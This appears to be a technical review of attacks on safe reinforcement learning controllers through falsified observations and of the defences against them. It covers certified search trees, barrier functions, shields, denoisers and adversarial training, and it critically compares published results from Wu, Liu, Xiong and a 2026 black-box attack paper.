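Suppose that, inside the box, the value of braking is between 4.6 and 5.5, keeping speed between 4.0 and 5.0, and accelerating between 2.0 and 3.9. The attacker might be able to make the policy brake or keep its speed, but cannot make it accelerate, because the highest value of accelerating is below the lowest value of braking.

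The box may contain position estimates that no permitted image produces, so the list may include actions that the attacker cannot cause. These extra actions can only lower the certified ε, so the safety guarantee still holds. If the action lists are exact, the certified ε is within one grid step of the true limit.

The paper's description of the algorithm includes a shortcut that would break this guarantee if implemented as written. When a larger ε adds no new action at some state, the search skips everything below that state. But the larger ε may add actions further down the tree, at states the attacker could already reach with a smaller ε. The proof depends on the search rechecking those states too.

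The three-action version of the example policy, which idles on readings between −0.04 and 0.04, shows what a certificate covers. The system starts at 0.38, the horizon is 15 steps, and the algorithm tries ε in increments of 0.05. At ε = 0.30, every permitted reading makes the policy push down until step 7. At step 7, x is 0.328 and the attacker can report 0.028, which would make the policy idle, so the tree splits. No branch passes 1 within 15 steps, so the algorithm accepts 0.30. At ε = 0.35, the attacker can make the policy idle at step 0, and x passes 1 at step 15, so the certified value is 0.30.

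Yet the attack with three false readings, described in the section on searches, pushes x past 1 at step 41 with errors of only 0.298. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only the first 15 steps, and x is 0.406 at step 15.

Wu and colleagues used horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in three simulated road scenarios. The search visited fewer than one in 10,000 nodes of the full tree at 10 steps, and fewer than one in 100,000 at 15. They capped each search at 500 nodes, although few searches reached the cap. If the car had five actions, the full 10-step tree would have about 12 million nodes, so the cap alone would keep the share visited below one in 20,000. A search on a fragile policy also ends early because it stops at the first unsafe branch. The small shares are therefore weak evidence that the method would stay fast on a robust policy over a long horizon.

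Neither the undefended policies nor those with standard adversarial training obtained meaningful certificates. Training on the bounds themselves worked better. In *interval bound propagation*, a program passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and obtains a range that must contain the output. The training loss then penalises output ranges in which another action could score highest. Wu and colleagues combined such a loss for the whole policy with a similar one for the position estimates. Of the methods they compared, only this combination did consistently well on both ordinary reward and certified safety.

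Each certificate covers one known starting state and requires a simulator that can apply any action in any state. The method also needs a short list of actions. A walking robot's motor commands vary continuously, so there are infinitely many branches to follow.

### Following whole sets of states

Other verifiers track sets of states instead of branches. They start from a set of states, compute a set that contains every possible next state and may contain others, and repeat. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, every rollout from the starting set is safe up to the horizon. The starting set can be the ε-neighbourhood of a state on a safe rollout, so this approach also covers physical perturbations.

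Each step can, however, add states that the system never reaches. If x lies between 0.05 and 0.10, the capped policy brings it to between 0.01 and 0.04. A simple verifier might bound the two terms of the equation separately, putting 1.2x between 0.06 and 0.12 and the push between −0.08 and −0.05, so the next x is between −0.02 and 0.07. This range is three times as wide as the true range because it pairs the largest x with the weakest push, a combination that the policy never produces. After eight such steps, the range extends from −1.08 to 1.10 and includes unsafe states, although the real system has settled near zero.

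More precise verifiers track how the action depends on the state, which reduces the error but takes more computation. According to Wu and colleagues, most work up to 2022 on verifying neural controllers assumed few state variables and inputs. Methods for camera-like inputs required further assumptions, such as an accurate model of the environment or a model that generates realistic images for every state.

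A *barrier function* can prove safety without step-by-step prediction. It is a function B of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and, under the chosen controller, never becomes negative once it is zero or above. Any run that starts with B at zero or above is therefore safe for all time. In the example, B(x) = 0.5 − |x| works for a controller that pushes at full strength whenever x is far from zero, because when |x| is below 0.5, its distance from that boundary then grows by 20% per step.

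The controller needs a margin to tolerate measurement error. Suppose it pushes with 0.1 when its reading exceeds 0.30 in magnitude and otherwise behaves like the capped policy. Each reading may be wrong by up to 0.03. When x is above 0.33, the reading is above 0.30 and the full push brings x down. When x is between 0.11 and 0.33, the push is at least 0.08, so the next x is at most 0.316. Smaller values stay small, and the same argument holds for negative x. Therefore, no sequence of reading errors of up to 0.03 can cause a failure, however long the run. A single physical shift from 0.38 is also harmless as long as x stays below 0.5.

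This proof depends on the growth factor of 1.2. If the real factor were 1.25, the full-strength boundary would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the controller could not recover from a shift to 0.41. For a robot, the designer has to find a suitable function and an accurate enough model of the dynamics.

### A bound on the cost of one false reading

Liu and colleagues take another route and limit the expected cost instead of excluding failure. Their bound for a single false reading, mentioned in the section on observation perturbations, is

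2Lε (pC + γC/(1 − γ))

L is the policy's sensitivity to its input, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and C is the largest cost of one step. A false reading within ε of the true state shifts at most Lε of the policy's probability from some actions to others.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, Lε is 0.05, the bracket is 0.1 + 99 = 99.1, and the bound is about 9.9. The cost limit in the paper's training runs was 5.

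The bound is loose mainly because of the 99, which is the discounted cost if every step after an action chosen on a false reading is unsafe. The readings are correct again from the next step, so a policy that recovers well would incur little further cost. If no action available in that state led to an expected cost above 5, the same argument would give a bound of 0.5.

The factor of 2 is also unnecessary. Any probability removed from some actions is added to others, so the harm is at most the 5% of probability that moved times the difference in cost between the worst and best actions. This halves the bound to about 5.

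Liu and colleagues interpret the p term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the bound barely supports it, because lowering p from 0.1 to zero changes the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90.

For policies without randomness, the bound is useless whenever a false reading changes the action at all. If x is 0.05 and the capped policy reads 0.06, it pushes with 0.06 instead of 0.05, which does no harm. But all of the probability has moved to a different action, so the bound becomes 198, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100. A policy that adds only a little random noise to its actions has nearly the same problem, since halving the noise roughly doubles L.

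### A detector and a backup policy

Engineers can reduce the number of failures even without a proof. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues added a *shield* to each policy they had attacked. When a detector classifies the current state as dangerous, a backup policy chooses the action instead of the original policy. The shield doesn't change the original policy, so the engineer needs no access to its weights.

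The detector is trained on the simulations that the attack produced, with every state in a safe run labelled safe and every state after a successful perturbation labelled unsafe. It learns where the original policy fails, so it may label a state unsafe even if another policy could recover from it. The backup policy is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the detector classifies the state as safe, plus the safety score.

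In the example, suppose the detector responds when x exceeds 0.39 and the backup pushes with the full 0.1. After a shift from 0.38 to 0.41, the backup brings x to 0.392 and then to 0.370, where the capped policy takes over and finishes the task. If the detector responded only above 0.45, the system would still be safe, since the backup can recover from anything below 0.5. But the capped policy would take over again at about 0.44 and let x rise, so x would hover around 0.45 forever, a fault that a test of safety alone would miss.

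Xiong and colleagues tested the shield in two ways. They replayed their search against the original policies with the shield in place and counted how many failures the shield prevented. They then ran a new search against the shielded policies and counted how many fewer unsafe states it found.

| System | Failures averted | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3 policies) | 91.4–97.9% | 28.0–48.2% |
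| HalfCheetah (6) | 88.2–97.9% | 34.5–67.3% |
| Ant (5) | 82.6–96.0% | 66.2–94.0% |
| Humanoid | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 100% | 94.7% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 100% | 100% |
| Helicopter | 100% | 100% |
| F-16 | 96.4% | 96.7% |

For the humanoid, the shield prevented 92% of the failures found by searching against the original policy, but a new search against the shielded policy still found 77% as many unsafe states as the first. If both searches ran the same number of simulations, the failure rate fell only from 2.00% to about 1.5%. The new search's results, in the right-hand column, better show how the shield would perform against a determined attacker, who can test attacks on the shielded policy. On the simpler systems the two measures agree, perhaps because the detector's training data covered most of the dangerous region.

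The shield changed the average reward by only 5.78%. Xiong and colleagues state that it offers no guarantee. Some perturbed states may be unrecoverable, the detector has learned only from attacks that the search found, and a backup policy trained by reinforcement learning may be unreliable.

### Repairing false readings

This shield assumes that its detector receives the true state. If an attacker falsifies the readings, the detector may receive the same false values as the policy. For that case, Xiong and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that uses the history of readings.

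One defense trains a network to compress and reconstruct sequences of observations recorded while the policy runs normally. The network reconstructs familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large gap between an observation and its reconstruction suggests an attack. When the gap in any coordinate exceeds a threshold, a second network, the denoiser, replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one.

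Xiong and colleagues train the denoiser on attacked observations paired with the correct values. They create these pairs by applying attacks to the recorded data, so no robot has to run under attack, and risk falling, during training. They report that the method performs about as well as adversarial training against four kinds of attack on simulated robots, without reducing performance when there is no attack. They measured reward, so the result doesn't show how often the robots entered an unsafe set.

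Recordings of normal runs also contain few of the states a robot passes through once an attack begins to succeed, so the denoiser has to work from unfamiliar sequences when correct readings matter most. And an attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

Combining the denoiser with the earlier shield could remove the shield's protection, because the denoiser may discard a correct reading after a real gust. If a gust moves the example system from 0.38 to 0.41, the shield alone would keep it safe. But if the denoiser replaces that reading with the expected 0.376, the shield's detector doesn't trigger, and if this keeps happening, x drifts past 1. A designer who wants protection from both gusts and false readings needs a way to distinguish them, such as a second sensor.

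### Training under attack

The remaining defences change the policy itself. In adversarial training, the policy gathers its experience while an attacker falsifies its readings, and it learns to act well anyway. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [V_r − λ (V_c − κ)]

where V_r and V_c are the expected reward and safety cost under attack and κ is the cost limit. The multiplier λ works like a price on cost. It rises while the cost is above the limit, which pushes the policy towards safer behaviour, and falls otherwise. Training starts with a small ε and increases it gradually, because a strong attacker at the start would keep the policy from exploring.

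Another method penalises the policy for changing its action when a reading is false. The policy gathers its experience without an attack, but the training loss includes the difference between its action probabilities for a true reading and for a false one within ε. Zhang and colleagues developed this penalty for ordinary reinforcement learning, using the action-difference attack to generate the false readings. Liu and colleagues also tried generating them with their maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

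The table gives the reward without an attack and the safety cost under whichever of these two attacks did more harm. For each policy, ε was the same in training and testing.

| Task | Undefended | Action-difference penalty | Trained against maximum cost | Trained against maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 184 | 534, 14 | 506, 0.02 | 498, 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 79 | 339, 52 | 263, 13 | 226, 6.6 |
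| Ant-Run | 703, 121 | 700, 123 | 615, 5.3 | 596, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 89 | 436, 126 | 270, 9.0 | 275, 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 24 | 600, 73 | 310, 11 | 358, 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 81 | 198, 82 | 122, 9.0 | 123, 5.7 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost on every task, often by more than 90%. But the policies trained against the maximum-reward attack still exceeded the cost limit of 5 on three of the six tasks, and those trained against the maximum-cost attack exceeded it on five. Adversarial training also reduced the reward earned without an attack by 10% to 56%.

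The action-difference penalty kept most of the reward but clearly helped only on Car-Run. On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the penalised policies had higher costs under attack than the undefended ones. The versions with stronger attackers failed to learn the task in 4 of 12 cases. Liu and colleagues explain that these attackers pick false readings at which the policy would take highly rewarded actions. The penalty pulls the policy's behaviour at those readings towards less rewarding actions, so the policy stops exploring high-reward states. Some of the failed policies had zero cost under attack, but only because they hardly moved.

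Adversarial training helps with more than one learning algorithm. With FOCOPS, another method for learning under a cost limit, training against the maximum-cost attack lowered the cost under the maximum-reward attack from 49 to 0.6 on Car-Circle. Reward without an attack fell by only 12%.

In theory, adversarial training could also provide a proof of safety. Liu and colleagues show that if a policy's cost stays within the limit under the strongest possible attacker, it stays within the limit under every attacker with the same perturbation budget. But the attackers in their experiments follow gradients through approximate critics, so a low cost against them shows only that they didn't find a violation, not that none exists.

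### When another attack reverses the ranking

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Its attack, which works through a substitute policy, produced these average costs at ε = 0.10:

| Policy | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
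| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Trained against maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained against maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Action-difference penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Maximum-cost penalty | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum-reward penalty | 31.3 | 13.8 | did not learn the task |

In this test, the penalties look better than adversarial training on every task. The results on CarCircle conflict most with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured a cost of 91 for a maximum-cost-penalty policy under their maximum-cost attack. The same kind of policy has a cost of 0.8 in this test.

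The budgets explain part of the disagreement. The CarCircle policies were trained with ε rising to 0.05, and the drone policies with ε rising to 0.025. If both papers measure ε in the same units, the 2026 test used two and four times those budgets. Adversarial training prepares a policy for errors up to a certain size, so a cost of 65 at twice that size doesn't contradict a cost of 9 at the original size. Under random noise at the larger budget, the adversarially trained CarCircle policies had costs between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended policy.

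A larger budget cannot explain the penalised policy's low cost. Every false reading allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the strongest attack at 0.10 must harm a given policy at least as much as the strongest at 0.05. Episode length cannot explain it either, because episodes lasted 300 steps in both tests of this task. Either the 2026 attack missed perturbations that the older one would have found, or the released policy is unusually robust.

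The 2026 test used only one policy for each defence, whereas the older figure is an average over five, so the tested policy may have been unusual. The older results make this unlikely, because they give a standard deviation of 17 around the average of 91. If one of the five policies had a cost near 1, the other four would have to average about 114, and the standard deviation over all episodes would be at least 45. So if the released policy is one of the five, and the reported standard deviation covers all their episodes together, the newer attack must have missed perturbations that raise the cost.

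The substitute policy isn't the main reason, because the attack reached a cost of only 7.5 even with the real policy's gradients. The attack isn't weak in general either, since it reached a cost of 81 against the undefended CarCircle policy at ε = 0.05, close to the maximum-reward attack's 89. Its learned danger score may poorly predict which misreadings endanger this particular policy. Running the older maximum-cost attack on the released policy would show whether that is the reason.

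Until someone does so, the two low figures are weaker evidence than the high ones. The cost of 65 shows that adversarial training does not protect the CarCircle policy at ε = 0.10, whereas the cost of 0.8 shows only that one attack failed against the penalised policy. An attack at half the budget has already succeeded against policies trained in the same way.

In the DroneRun column, adversarial training appears to raise the cost from 66 to as much as 210. This may be because the substitute used in the attack matched the adversarially trained policies better than the undefended one, not because training made them more fragile. The substitute attack was weak against the undefended policy, whose cost reached 267 when the attacker used that policy's real gradients.

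### The price of a safety margin

Protection also reduced reward in the 2026 tests. On DroneRun, a penalty on action changes lowered the reward without an attack from 1,137 to 553. Losing about half the reward counts against a defence even if the low costs hold up.

Some loss of reward is unavoidable when readings may be false. Suppose a car's speed limit is 1.5 metres per second and its speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.10. A car that holds its reading at 1.45 may be driving at 1.55, so a policy that reacts only to the current reading must hold it at 1.40 or below. If reward is proportional to speed, holding 1.40 earns about 3% less reward than holding 1.45, whether or not anyone attacks. The losses in Liu and colleagues' results are much larger, at 10% to 56%, which suggests that their training often made policies more cautious than the perturbation budget required, or simply worse.

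A margin can also arise without any training against attacks. In the 2026 experiments, some CarRun policies trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly and earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the usual undefended policy. They had no unsafe steps at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker used the policies' real gradients. At 0.20 the margin was too small, and they had 29 to 68 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

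A robot's owner can also try to spoil the recordings from which such an attacker learns. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested this by adding noise or random behaviour to the 20 recorded episodes. On DroneCircle, the safety cost caused by the attack fell in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 15% and 70% of its former level. On DroneRun, it rose by a factor of up to 25. The changes also made the recordings much less useful for their legitimate purpose. A policy trained to imitate the clean DroneCircle recordings earned a reward of 740, while policies trained on the altered ones earned at most 387.
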